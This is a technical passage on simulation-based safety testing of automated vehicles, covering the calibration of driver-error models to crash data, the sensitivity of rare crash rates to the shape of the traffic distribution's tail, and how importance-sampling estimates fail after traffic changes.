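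In the version of the test that Liu and colleagues released in 2025, a standard formula sets each car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. The formula's parameters come from two earlier fits, one to recordings from Waymo's cars and one to the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, whose report dates from 2006. Lane changes use the default settings of SUMO, the traffic simulator on which the group built TeraSim.

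Researchers designed these models for traffic without crashes, so the models cannot produce realistic crashes on their own. The Michigan group adds crashes by making the simulated drivers commit errors. They start from a federal study of crash causes, which attributes 41% of crashes to failures to notice something, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor execution and 7% to sleep. In the simulation, each vehicle has a small probability at every time step of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. Depending on where this happens, it can cause a dangerous cut-in, a left turn across oncoming traffic or a failure to yield at a roundabout.

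Sun and colleagues give each error three settings: a condition that makes it possible, the behaviour that follows, and a probability. For a rear-end crash, the condition might be a vehicle within 20 metres ahead that is at least 5 metres per second slower. The tester can change the probability without changing the other two.

A traffic model can also produce crashes if it makes extreme behaviour more likely in ordinary driving. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares two distributions for the random part of human driving. With a Gaussian (the bell curve), simulated traffic had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, where the real rate of about 2 per million miles would have produced around 71. With a shifted power law, which makes such behaviour much more common, the simulated rate was 3.1 per million miles.

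The paper reports that this second rate does not differ significantly from the real one. However, if it used the same test formula for both models, the published test statistic implies only about four simulated crashes, so the agreement is weak evidence. The Gaussian model's failure is clearer evidence that two models can describe everyday driving about equally well and still give completely different crash rates, because crashes depend on behaviour that ordinary recordings rarely contain.

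### Calibration to crash statistics

The first guesses at the error probabilities will not reproduce real crash figures. To correct them, Liu and colleagues multiply the probability of each error i by a factor I_i and predict the frequency of each crash type k as

R̂_k = Σ_i A_ki × I_i

where A_ki is the part of that frequency that comes from error i. An optimiser then looks for the factors that bring the predicted frequencies as close as possible to the real ones, measured by the sum of the absolute differences. Each factor has to stay between 0.5 and 2. The group then runs the simulation with the new probabilities and repeats the process.

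Suppose, as a made-up example, that in simulation overlooking the car ahead causes 1.0 rear-end crashes per million miles, and overlooking a crossing car causes 0.2 rear-end crashes and 0.8 side-on crashes. Suppose also that the real rates are 1.7 rear-end and 1.2 side-on. Only the second error causes side-on crashes, so its factor is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. It therefore accounts for 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 of the real rear-end crashes. The first error accounts for the other 1.4, so its factor is 1.4/1.0 = 1.4.

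Different sets of factors can produce the same crash totals. Suppose two errors cause only rear-end crashes, 0.5 per million miles each, and the target is 1.2. Factors of 1.8 and 0.6 then fit exactly as well as 0.6 and 1.8, and human drivers crash equally often in both versions. But an automated vehicle that copes with one error and not the other would crash three times as often in one version as in the other. Matching human crash statistics is therefore a weaker check on p0 than it seems, because the tested vehicle may be vulnerable to a different mix of errors than human drivers are.

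Once the errors are calibrated, the test makes the most threatening vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent by multiplying their natural probability by 3,000. Liu and colleagues cap the result at 0.1 for crashes at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. An error with a natural probability of one in a million then occurs three times in a thousand, and a crash that follows it gets an importance weight of about 1/3,000. The simulator predicts which manoeuvres are dangerous by using a model of a human driver in place of the tested system. A poor prediction only makes the test less efficient, but a wrong error probability directly distorts the crash rate because the weight does not correct it.

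### The result for Autoware

The group tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software designed to drive without human supervision under set conditions. The software drove laps of a virtual copy of Mcity, the university's test facility, which has an urban main road, six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The operational design domain was daytime city driving in sunny or cloudy weather, with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour.

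After about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles. Their figure for human drivers is 3.00 per million miles, so Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often. The testers gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users instead of simulated camera and radar data, so the rate excludes failures to see other vehicles, a prominent problem in the OpenPilot evaluation. It also excludes laps on which the software behaved abnormally, for example by getting stuck.

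In some of the crashes, Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout and did not slow down for a driver who was about to enter without yielding. It responded only once the other car was in its path. How often these crashes happen depends directly on how often simulated drivers fail to yield, which is one of the traffic model's calibrated error rates.

Liu and colleagues validated the simulated traffic against the same crash data they had used to set the error probabilities. With only human drivers, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data for 2016 to 2021. The shares of crash types and locations also resembled those in Ann Arbor. This match shows that the calibration worked, but a fair test of the model would need crashes from later years or another city. The group had no real data on traffic density, speed or waiting times at lights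 to compare with the simulation.

The choice of crash statistics greatly affects the comparison with human drivers. In a March 2025 paper, Sun and colleagues reported 4.16 crashes per thousand miles for Autoware and put the human rate at 1.86 per million, close to the national average for 2013. By those figures, Autoware crashed more than 2,000 times as often as a human driver. Most of the later drop to 1,000 times comes from the human figure, which rose by 61%, while the estimate for Autoware fell by 28%.

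The calibration target also affects the tested vehicle's crash rate. If the group had calibrated to 1.86 instead of 3.00, the simulated drivers would make about 38% fewer errors. If crashes are proportional to errors, Autoware would also have about 38% fewer crashes that begin with another driver's error.

### When crashes are not proportional to errors

The calibration also relies on this assumption, which is reasonable for many errors. For example, twice as many red-light runners will cause twice as many crashes in which the person hit had no chance to react.

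Proportionality fails when a crash needs two errors. Suppose two cars approach each other on crossing paths, each driver has a 1% probability of overlooking the other, and either driver could prevent the crash alone. The crash probability is 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. If phone use doubles each driver's probability of a lapse to 2%, the crash probability rises to 4 in 10,000, twice what proportionality predicts. This calculation assumes that the drivers err independently, but glare or fog can affect both at once, which makes a crash more likely.

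Sun and colleagues describe a simulated crash that involved successive errors. A car cut in sharply ahead of Autoware, which braked to a standstill and then pulled away very slowly. The driver behind failed to react and ran into it. If sharp cut-ins and inattentive followers each became twice as common, crashes of this kind would become about four times as common.

Liu and colleagues call proportionality a simplifying assumption that "holds only locally", so they limit the factors and repeat the calibration. Repetition usually helps, but it can fail in the extreme case where a crash type always needs two errors. Suppose such a crash occurs 1 time per million miles in the simulation and 1.5 times on the road. The formula raises both error rates by half, and the simulated frequency becomes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The next round cuts both error rates by a third, which returns the frequency to 1, and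 the cycle repeats. When a crash type also includes crashes from single errors, the swings shrink and the simulation approaches the target. The close match for Michigan suggests that this happened there.

A traffic model that matches human traffic well can still lead to a wrong crash rate for an automated vehicle. If crashes on crossing paths double in a city because drivers have become less attentive, each driver's lapse rate has risen by a factor of only √2, or 41%, because both drivers have to err for a crash to happen. An automated vehicle that insists on its right of way, as Autoware did, may crash whenever the other driver overlooks it, so its crash rate would also rise by 41%. A tester who scaled the old estimate in line with the city's crash statistics would double it, which is too high.

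### What goes out of date

In the Michigan test, five parts of the traffic model can become outdated.

| Part | Source in the Michigan test | What makes it outdated | Data for an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter frequencies | Simulated traffic volumes, with no real counts to check them | More traffic, new routes, different hours of service | Traffic and turning counts, cut-ins per mile |
| Ordinary driving | Recordings from Waymo's cars and a study of 100 cars, default lane-change settings | Closer following, more driver assistance, more automated vehicles | Recorded trajectories of many drivers |
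| Error rates | Study of crash causes, then calibration | Phone use, enforcement, automatic braking in other cars | Crash records by type, since few lapses leave another trace |
| Crash targets | Michigan crashes, 2016 to 2021 | Safer or riskier traffic, changes in which crashes people report | Recent crash counts and miles driven for the same kind of roads |
| Map | Mcity | New junctions, speed limits, signal timing, roadworks | A current survey or digital map |

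The crash rates used to calibrate a traffic model can change even when driving does not. Official statistics include only reported crashes, while a simulator records every contact. If a state raised the damage threshold for reporting, its reported crash rate would fall, and a tester who recalibrated to the new figures would make the simulated drivers too careful.

None of the Michigan papers measures how quickly these parts become outdated, but the design lets testers replace an outdated part and keep the rest. The authors do not make this argument explicitly, but they do say that the test is compatible with various traffic models and that testers can adjust the probability of each error to make the simulated crashes match real data. *TeraSim-World* (2025) extends the simulator to other places. It takes the map and the traffic demand as separate inputs and lets users replace the model of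 driver behaviour.

Data on ordinary driving take fairly few miles to collect. *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (2025) checks simulated traffic against real traffic by the average time gap between vehicles, the average distance at which they change lanes, and how often other cars cut in. At the rate in the 2016 lane-change study, one closing cut-in per 7.64 miles, a test fleet would record about 1,300 in 10,000 miles, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 3%. Rare manoeuvres, like crashes, take far more driving to measure because few occur per mile.

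Estimating error rates requires crash data, which accumulates slowly. Liu and colleagues note that collisions at roundabouts make up less than 10% of the total. At 3 crashes per million miles, collecting 100 roundabout crashes, enough for a relative error of 10%, takes at least 333 million miles of human driving. In a city where people drive a billion miles a year, that would take at least four months. In a smaller town it would take years, and drivers' habits might change in the meantime.

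The parts of the model also depend on one another, which limits how far a tester can update one alone. If drivers begin to follow more closely, the same lapses of attention cause more rear-end crashes, so a tester who updates the following distances but keeps the old error rates will simulate more crashes. Real crashes may not have risen as much, because drivers who follow closely may also pay more attention. Only new crash data can show whether the simulated increase matches the real one.

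The map poses a similar problem. The Michigan group calibrated simulated drivers on Mcity's roads to match the mix of crashes in Ann Arbor. If roundabouts are more common at Mcity than in the city, the calibration has to lower drivers' error rates at roundabouts to get the right share of crashes there, and those rates would be too low on a map of a real city. It is safer to update the map and traffic volumes first, then the model of ordinary driving, and to recalibrate the error rates last, because calibration can hide mistakes in the other parts by compensating for them.

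## Why a small change in traffic can multiply the crash rate

When Liu and colleagues calibrate their traffic model, they assume that twice as many driver errors cause twice as many crashes. This rule does not hold when encounters become slightly more severe instead of more frequent. If every driver who cuts in leaves a little less time, the number of cut-ins stays the same, but the few that the vehicle cannot handle may become several times as common. The size of the increase depends on the tail of the traffic distribution, which covers the rare, extreme encounters.

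### Three kinds of tail

Suppose that a single variable x measures how severe a cut-in is, and that the system crashes whenever x exceeds a threshold t. The inverse of the time to collision could play this role. If x has an exponential distribution with mean m, the crash probability is

P = e^(−t/m)

A probability of one in a million puts the threshold at 13.8 times the mean. If the mean rises by 10%, the same threshold is only 12.6 times the new mean, and the probability becomes 3.5 in a million. In general, multiplying the mean by k multiplies the probability by

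(1/P)^(1 − 1/k)

If every time to collision shrinks by 9%, for example from 10 seconds to 9.1, the mean inverse time to collision rises by 10%. In the Michigan lane-change study, time to collision largely determined whether the car crashed, and P was about 6.7 per million. If a threshold of this kind had been the only cause of crashes there, a 10% rise in the mean inverse time to collision would have roughly tripled the crash rate, from about 0.9 to 2.6 per million miles.

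The tail of a normal distribution falls off even faster. The probability of exceeding a threshold five standard deviations above the mean is 2.87 in ten million. If the mean rises by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 4.5 standard deviations away and the probability is 34 in ten million, about 12 times as high. Increasing the standard deviation by 10% instead multiplies the original probability by 9.6.

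A power law has a much heavier tail:

P = (s/t)^α

where s is the scale and α the exponent. With an exponent of 3, a one-in-a-million event lies at 100 times the scale. A 10% larger scale multiplies its probability by only 1.1³, or 1.33. But if the exponent falls from 3 to 2.7, the probability rises to 100^(−2.7), or about 4 in a million. Ordinary encounters barely register that change, since the median of x rises by less than 3%.

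The table shows by how much each change multiplies the probability of an event, depending on how rare the event was before.

| Tail and change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean up 10% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Normal, mean up half a standard deviation | 4.8 | 10.5 | 19 |
| Normal, standard deviation up 10% | 2.5 | 7.8 | 25 |
| Power law, scale up 10% | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
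| Power law, exponent from 3 to 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 |

A change in traffic has a larger relative effect on the frequency of rarer scenarios, except when the change only rescales a power law. A safer vehicle crashes only in rarer scenarios, so its crash rate is lower but changes by a larger factor when traffic changes.

By the same arithmetic, slightly milder traffic can make crashes much rarer. If the mean of the exponential falls by 10%, a one-in-a-million event becomes a one-in-4.6-million event. In the normal example, lowering the mean by half a standard deviation cuts the probability to a fifteenth. Changes in the mean and the standard deviation can also cancel out. Suppose drivers cut in more closely on average but vary less, so that the mean rises by half a standard deviation and the standard deviation shrinks by 10%. The threshold is still 4.5/0.9 = 5 new standard deviations from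 the mean, so the crash probability is unchanged. A tester who monitored only the mean would have expected twelve times as many crashes.

### Reading the sensitivity from stored crashes

Real crash sets are rarely simple thresholds. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, start from a formula that holds for a crash set of any shape. For a parameter θ of the traffic distribution,

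d ln P / dθ = average of d ln p(x)/dθ over the crashes

The left side is the relative change in the crash probability per unit change in the parameter. The right side depends only on the scenarios that ended in a crash, in the proportions in which they would occur in real traffic. A tester who has used importance sampling already has these crashes and their weights, so the calculation requires no new simulation runs.

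For an exponential variable, the formula says that a 1% rise in the mean raises the crash probability by roughly

(average x among crashes)/m − 1

per cent. In the one-in-a-million example the crashes average 14.8 times the mean, so the sensitivity is 13.8, and a 1% rise adds about 14%. Now suppose instead that a software fault strikes at random in one of every million cut-ins, however mild. The average x among crashes is then simply m, and the sensitivity is zero. Rarity alone doesn't make a crash rate sensitive to traffic. The crashes also have to come from unusual scenarios.

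Dupuis and colleagues sought bounds that cover every event of a given rarity, without a separate simulation for each. The standard Cramér–Rao-type inequality is nearly useless here. For a one-in-a-million event and a change in an exponential mean, it guarantees only that the sensitivity is below 1,000, while the sensitivity in the threshold example is 13.8. Their bound is much tighter. For a shift in the mean of a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations, it is roughly the square root of 2 ln(1/P), where P is the event's probability. At a probability of 2.87 in ten million, this gives about 5.5, and the exact sensitivity for the five-standard-deviation threshold is 5.2. No crash set of that rarity, whatever its shape, can be much more sensitive to such a shift than the simple threshold.

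### What the choice of curve decides

These calculations assume that the shape of the tail is known, but the recordings provide little evidence about it. If the simulated car crashes in about 6.7 of every million closing lane changes, it should crash in roughly one of the 173,692 that the Michigan study recorded. The density p0 in the crash set therefore comes almost entirely from a curve that the researchers fitted to milder encounters and extended to more severe ones.

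Two curves can agree on the milder encounters and disagree about crashes. The generalized Pareto distribution has the tail

P(x > t) = (1 + ξt/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. As ξ approaches zero, it turns into an exponential. Take ξ = 0.05 and choose σ so that the mean equals that of the exponential. The share of encounters above the mean is then 35.8%, against 36.8% for the exponential, and the share above three times the mean is 5.3% against 5.0%. At 13.8 times the mean, the generalized Pareto gives 18 in a million and the exponential gives 1. With 1,000 recordings, the standard error of a fitted ξ is about 0.03, so the data could not reliably tell the two apart.

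Zhao and colleagues faced this choice for the inverse time to collision. They compared the candidates by the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how closely a curve fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. The scores for the exponential and the Pareto differed by 0.23%. Because the score adds up the fit over all recordings, it depends mostly on ordinary lane changes, and a near tie is weak evidence that the tails agree. Huang and colleagues raised the same objection in 2017. They argued that when one curve has to describe all driving, normal behaviour determines the fit and the rare part may be badly wrong, which was one of their reasons for fitting the tail separately. In their own lane-change test, however, the single-curve and piecewise versions gave similar crash probabilities, so support for the objection comes more from their reasoning than from that test.

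A small difference in traffic could explain the ninefold gap between the crash probabilities in the 2016 and 2017 studies. In the exponential case, lowering the mean by 16% reduces the crash probability from 6.7 in a million to 0.74 in a million. Nobody has shown that this is what happened.

A tester's prediction after a change in traffic also depends on the curve. If all encounters become 10% more severe, the probability of exceeding the threshold becomes 3.5 times as high under the exponential and 2.2 times as high under the generalized Pareto with ξ = 0.05. A tester who refitted only the mean would carry the original error in the tail into the new estimate.

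### How much the fitted parameters can be off

Even with the right family of curves, the parameters come from a finite number of recordings. Huang and colleagues studied the consequences in 2019. They split the variance of the estimated crash probability P̂ into two parts:

Var(P̂) = Var(E[P̂ | θ̂]) + E[Var(P̂ | θ̂)]

θ̂ stands for the fitted traffic parameters. The first term is input uncertainty, and the second is simulation noise. A tester who treats θ̂ as the true values reports a confidence interval that accounts only for simulation noise.

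To measure the first term, Huang and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard method that imitates the collection of new data by resampling the old:

1. Fit the traffic model to the k recorded encounters, tune q and run the simulations once.
2. Draw k encounters from the recordings at random, with repeats allowed, and refit the model. Do this B times.
3. For each refitted model, multiply the weight of every stored run by its density under the refitted model divided by its density under the original fit, and recompute the crash probability.
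4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the B results.

Step 3 reduces the number of simulations. With 1,000 refits and 10,000 runs each, a conventional bootstrap would need ten million simulations, but this version needs only the original 10,000. Resampling worked less well when recordings were very scarce. With ten data points, nominal 95% intervals for the mean of an exponential distribution contained the true mean 85% of the time. Drawing the artificial data from the fitted curve instead raised this to 92%. With 100 data points, both variants came within about one percentage point of 95%.

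In the test with a normal variable and a threshold of 5, the researchers drew 10,000 samples of each size and calculated 95% intervals from each. The table shows the share of intervals that contained the true value, and their average width in units of one in ten million.

| Data points | Coverage, simulation noise only | Width, simulation noise only | Coverage, input uncertainty included | Width, input uncertainty included |
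|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.8 | 94.3% | 133 |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 0.3 | 94.4% | 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 0.3 | 94.9% | 2.2 |

Intervals calculated from the exact probability for each refitted curve had almost the same coverage and width, so reusing the old runs did not visibly reduce accuracy.

Coverage is low because the tail probability is sensitive to small errors in the fitted distribution. With 10,000 data points, the fitted mean is typically off by 1% of a standard deviation and the fitted standard deviation by 0.7%. Five standard deviations from the mean, these errors make the probability wrong by about a fifth. The intervals that ignored them extended only about 5% to either side of the estimate, so they usually missed the true probability. With 100 data points, the interval that accounted for these errors was on average 46 times as wide as the probability itself. An interval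 that wide is useless for certifying a vehicle, but the tester can see from it that the data cannot support an estimate.

In Huang and colleagues' example with 12,304 recorded lane changes, including input uncertainty raised the upper end of the interval by about half. They fitted exponential distributions to both the inverse gap and the inverse time to collision, although a Pareto distribution was the preferred choice for the gap in the 2016 study. They ran 100,000 simulations from a tuned distribution q.

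A simpler calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. With 12,304 recordings, the 95% interval for the mean of an exponential distribution extends about 1.8% either side of the estimate. If a crash depends on this variable alone and has an estimated probability of one in a million, that interval corresponds to a probability between 0.78 and 1.27 in a million. The range would be wider with two fitted variables, as in the study, or with rarer crashes, which the study may also have had.

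### Why the interval does not cover later traffic

The bootstrap resamples encounters from the original recordings, so its interval covers only the variation between samples of the same traffic. Those recordings contain no information about how much driving will change later. Huang and colleagues also assume that the chosen family of curves contains the true distribution.

In the one-in-a-million example, a 10% rise in the mean raises the true probability to 3.5 in a million, far above the interval's upper limit of 1.27 in a million. Collecting more recordings of the old traffic makes the interval a worse guide to the new traffic, because it narrows around the old probability. With 1.23 million recordings instead of 12,304, the interval would run from about 0.98 to 1.02 in a million.

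Fitting the wrong family of curves causes a similar failure even when traffic doesn't change. The interval is based only on refitted exponentials, so it doesn't account for the possibility of a heavier-tailed curve.

One practical response is to vary the parameters deliberately. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) notes that traffic density, vehicle performance and driving behaviour will change over the years, and it varies parameters for which it has no suitable data across plausible ranges. A tester could do the same with stored cut-ins by reweighting them so that their means are 5% and 10% higher. For the one-in-a-million exponential event, this raises the probability to 1.9 and 3.5 in a million. The 5% and 10% come from judgement, so these figures are not a confidence interval, but they show how small a change can outweigh the sampling error and which variables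 to monitor most closely.

### Are heavy tails safer or more dangerous?

In a theoretical paper, *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, Huang, Lam and Liu (2024) conclude that heavy-tailed problems are much more vulnerable to errors in the input distribution than light-tailed ones. The table of tails seems to suggest the opposite, since a 10% larger scale hardly affects a power law.

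A model that simply reuses recorded values omits the far tail of the distribution they came from. How much this affects the estimated probability that the sum of n independent draws exceeds a high threshold depends on how heavy that tail is. With a light tail, such as that of a normal or exponential distribution, a sum that exceeds the threshold usually does so because many draws are somewhat larger than usual, and recordings contain plenty of such values. With a heavy tail, the usual cause is a single enormous draw. If the recordings contain no value that large, the model cannot produce the event in the way it normally happens, and the estimate misses nearly all of the true probability.

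One experiment cut off the largest 0.1% of values and estimated a probability of about one in 100,000. The error was close to 100% for heavy-tailed Student's t-distributions with 2.5 and 4 degrees of freedom. Another experiment summed ten draws from a data set of limited size. Estimates for light-tailed distributions were centred near the true value with 1,000 data points, but estimates for power-law distributions needed about a million.

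The bootstrap failed in the same cases. For sums of normal draws, its 95% intervals contained the true value more than 90% of the time even with 100 data points, although the intervals were extremely wide at that size. For a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, coverage was far too low until the data set reached about ten million points. Fitting a generalized Pareto curve to the largest 5% of values helped with small samples but failed with large ones, where coverage fell to about 30% with 100,000 data points and to zero with a million. The curve only approximated the true tail, so the intervals narrowed around the wrong value as the sample grew. Fitting the curve to only the largest 0.5% of values mostly avoided this problem.

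The table shows the effect of changing a known parameter by a known amount, while the theory covers the case where the tester does not know the tail. The tester must then extrapolate beyond the recorded data, and the distance is longer when the tail is heavy. With 1,000 recordings, the largest value is typically around the one-in-a-thousand level. A one-in-a-million event lies at about 1.5 times that value for a normal distribution, twice that value for an exponential, and ten times for a power law with exponent 3.

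The probability is about as sensitive to the exponent of a power law as it is to the mean of an exponential. If a power-law variable is divided by its scale, the logarithm of the result is exponential with mean 1/α. Lowering α from 3 to 2.7 raises that mean by 11%, so the probability rises by a factor of 4, close to the factor of 3.5 for a 10% rise in the mean of an exponential. A heavy tail therefore makes the estimate less sensitive to change if all encounters become more severe in the same proportion, but not if the extreme ones become more extreme relative to the rest.

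The theorems about sums do not apply directly to a cut-in that the simulator generates with a single draw. If the crash threshold lies beyond every recorded value, a model that only replays recordings gives a crash probability of zero, whether the true tail is light or heavy. The type of tail matters more for car-following, where the simulator draws the lead car's acceleration afresh at every step. A crash might then follow from a run of fairly hard braking or from one extreme stop, and recordings are much more likely to contain the run of fairly hard braking. Successive accelerations are not independent in real driving, so the comparison with sums is only an analogy.

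A light-tailed fit is reassuring only if the true distribution is also light-tailed. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, prove that if the true distribution may lie anywhere within a fixed distance of a normal one, the worst-case probability of exceeding a threshold falls no faster than about the inverse square of that threshold, which is a power law.

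Huang and colleagues recommend that testers who do not know which kind of tail they have estimate its heaviness from the largest recorded values. In their experiments, the moment estimator, which does this, correctly identified heavy tails with 10,000 data points but could not reliably rank how heavy they were. If the tail is heavy, they advise collecting clearly more than n/P data points, which means well over a million encounters for a one-in-a-million crash that depends on a single draw. At one closing lane change per 7.64 miles, the 98 cars in the Michigan study would have needed more than eleven years to record that many, and the method would still depend on drivers having behaved the same way throughout.

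## When the sampling method no longer fits the traffic

Suppose that a tester knows the new traffic distribution p1 exactly and reweights the stored runs to it. The estimate is again right on average, but because q is still tuned to p0, a single study can land far from the truth. How far depends on the variance. One run contributes I(x)p1(x)/q(x), which averages P1, the crash probability under p1. Its squared contribution averages ∫ I(x) p1(x)²/q(x) dx, because one factor q cancels. For n runs, therefore,

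Var(P̂1) = (1/n) × (∫ I(x) p1(x)²/q(x) dx − P1²)

The integral is large when p1 is much larger than q in some part of the crash set.

### One failure type

Take again a system that crashes whenever an exponential severity x exceeds a threshold t. If the new traffic has mean m and the sampler is exponential with mean s, then

p1(x)²/q(x) = (s/m²) × e^(−(2/m − 1/s)x)

This falls as x grows only if 2/m is larger than 1/s, which means s > m/2. A sampler with a smaller mean produces the infinite variance that Owen warned of. With a larger mean, the integral gives

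relative error = √((s² e^(t/s) / (m(2s − m)) − 1) / n)

In the one-in-a-million example, the original mean is 1 and the threshold is 13.8. Cross-entropy tuning sets s to the average severity among crashes, 14.8. With 10,000 runs, the relative error is 4.3% in the old traffic. If the mean rises by 10%, the crash probability rises 3.5-fold, but the relative error of the reweighted estimate falls to 4.1%. If the mean doubles, the error falls to 3.0%. The variance becomes infinite only when the mean reaches 29.6, about twice the crash threshold.

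The old sampler still works well because the crashes still lie just beyond the threshold, where q draws most of its scenarios. The traffic change mainly makes those crashes more common. After a moderate change, a tester with one well-understood failure type can usually reweight the old runs.

Even when the variance is finite, an estimate can take too many runs to be useful. If tuning had left the mean severity at its original value of 1, the variance would stay finite until the traffic's mean severity doubled, but the tester would still need about a million runs per crash in the old traffic, as in ordinary simulation. In the Michigan study, tuning for crashes barely changed the gaps, so that sampler would be inefficient if new traffic or new software produced crashes that depend on the gap.

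An estimate with infinite variance can still be useful. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, studied normal distributions, for which the estimate has finite variance only if the sampler's variance exceeds half the traffic's. Suppose crashes occur from five standard deviations above the mean. Cross-entropy tuning looks for the normal distribution closest to those crashes, and its standard deviation is only 0.18 times the traffic's, so the estimate has infinite variance even before traffic changes. Yet Beh and colleagues prove that it converges with far fewer runs than ordinary simulation. The enormous weights fall on crashes far beyond the threshold, which contribute almost nothing to the rate. A tester who also wants finite variance can shift the sampler's mean and keep its spread the same as the traffic's.

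### Two failure types

The serious problem arises when a change in traffic makes a different kind of crash common. Suppose type A crashes follow hard cut-ins and have a probability of one in a million per encounter, both before and after the change. Type B crashes involve electric scooters. Their probability was one in a billion when the developer tuned q, but has risen to one in a million because scooters have become so popular. The true crash probability has doubled, from one to two in a million.

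The old sampler draws an A crash in every second run and a B crash once in 100,000 runs. For the old traffic this was a sensible choice, since B crashes made up a thousandth of the total. Under p1, each A crash has a weight of 0.000002 and each B crash a weight of

0.000001 / 0.00001 = 0.1

In 10,000 runs, the tester expects 0.1 B crashes. The possible results are as follows.

| B crashes drawn | Share of studies | Estimate, per million | Estimate ÷ true value |
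|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| One | 9.0% | 11 | 5.5 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 21 or more | 10.5 or more |

The method is unbiased because its estimates average exactly 2 per million, the true rate, over all studies. However, no single study comes close to that rate. Nine in ten give half the true rate, and the rest give a rate that is far too high. A developer usually runs only one study, so it will most likely get half the true rate.

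The studies without a B crash also look precise, because their 5,000 or so A crashes give a 95% confidence interval that extends only 2% either side of the estimate. The tester therefore has no reason to suspect that 10,000 runs are too few. The true relative error, calculated from the variance formula, is 158%. Reducing it to 10% would take 2.5 million runs with the old sampler, compared with 50 million in ordinary simulation.

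*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this for a normal variable with failures in both tails and a sampler centred on one of them. If each tail starts 4.75 standard deviations from the mean, each has a probability of about one in a million, and the sampler draws from the other tail about once in 10²¹ runs. For any realistic number of runs, the estimate therefore settles on the probability of one tail. A follow-up, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), explains that the results look the same as they would if the crash set were smaller.

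The 2020 paper also tests a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions. Cross-entropy tuning with a single normal distribution found only one of the regions, and its estimates were about 50% too low even though the reported relative error was mostly under 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Both methods used the correct traffic distribution. A change in traffic makes such errors more likely, because a region that was negligible during tuning can become important later.

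### How many runs are enough?

A well-known result seems to tell the tester when to stop. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that under certain conditions the necessary and sufficient number of runs is roughly

n ≈ e^D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the distribution of crashes in real traffic. To calculate D, the tester divides the density of each crash among real crashes by its density under q, takes the logarithm, and averages over real crashes.

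For the exponential example this gives about 15 runs, a plausible minimum for a well-tuned sampler, but for the two failure types it gives far too few. Half of real crashes are now type A, and q also draws A half the time, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The other half are type B, with a ratio of 0.5/0.00001 = 50,000 and a logarithm of 10.8. The average logarithm is 5.4, which gives e^5.4, or about 224 runs, and a study of that size would miss B 99.8% of the time.

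The rule assumes that the logarithms cluster around their average, but here half are 0 and half are 10.8. The full theorem allows for this spread and guarantees a small error only with about 11 million runs or more. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the discrepancy to averaging logarithms, which reduces the influence of rare, large weights. In this example, the average squared ratio under q, which determines the variance, is about 25,000, over a hundred times the figure from the logarithms.

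Beh and colleagues replace the approximate rule with an exact condition. As crashes become rarer and the number of runs, n, grows, the estimate converges if and only if the ratio for a randomly chosen real crash becomes negligible compared with n. In this example, where the ratio is 50,000 for half of all crashes, the condition correctly requires n to be many times 50,000. They also prove that drawing more and more crashes is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. The 5,000 A crashes, for example, contain no information about B.

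Both results require the tester to know how real crashes are distributed, including crashes not yet seen. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this limitation of their theorem and turn to checks that use only the sample.

### What weight diagnostics can detect

The most common check is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

which equals the number of weights when all are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Applied to the crashes in a study without a B crash, it gives 5,000 out of 5,000, a perfect score. One B crash reduces it to 1.2. The check therefore warns the tester only after the estimate has jumped.

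Including the runs without a crash does not help. Uneventful scenarios make up nearly all of real traffic and half of the sample, so their weight is about 2. A scooter scenario with a weight of 0.1 does not stand out among them. The effective sample size over all 10,000 runs is about 5,000 whether or not a B crash is present. The weight of 0.1 is dangerous because the scenario ends in a crash, which the tester learns only by simulating it. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a version of the effective sample size based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it too uses only the weights in the sample.

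The reported standard error has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, however poorly the sampler fits, the reported error will probably fall below any chosen tolerance by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance. Their limit on that sample size is astronomically large, but they also give an example with a practical number of draws. They used draws of 100 fair-coin tosses to estimate a quantity for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The reported error stayed fairly small up to a million draws, while the actual error was much larger.

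Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest dividing the largest weight by the sum of the weights and averaging this over repeated samples. A result below about 0.01 would count as safe. For the crashes in the two-type example, the average over many studies of 10,000 runs is about 0.08, which would fail the check. But nine studies in ten give 0.0002, so the tester would have to repeat the study many times to notice the problem, and those repeats would eventually draw B crashes anyway. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a similar counterexample, in which a sampler chooses evenly among a very large number of points while the target puts about half its probability on one of them. The sampler passes the check until the number of draws approaches the number of points.

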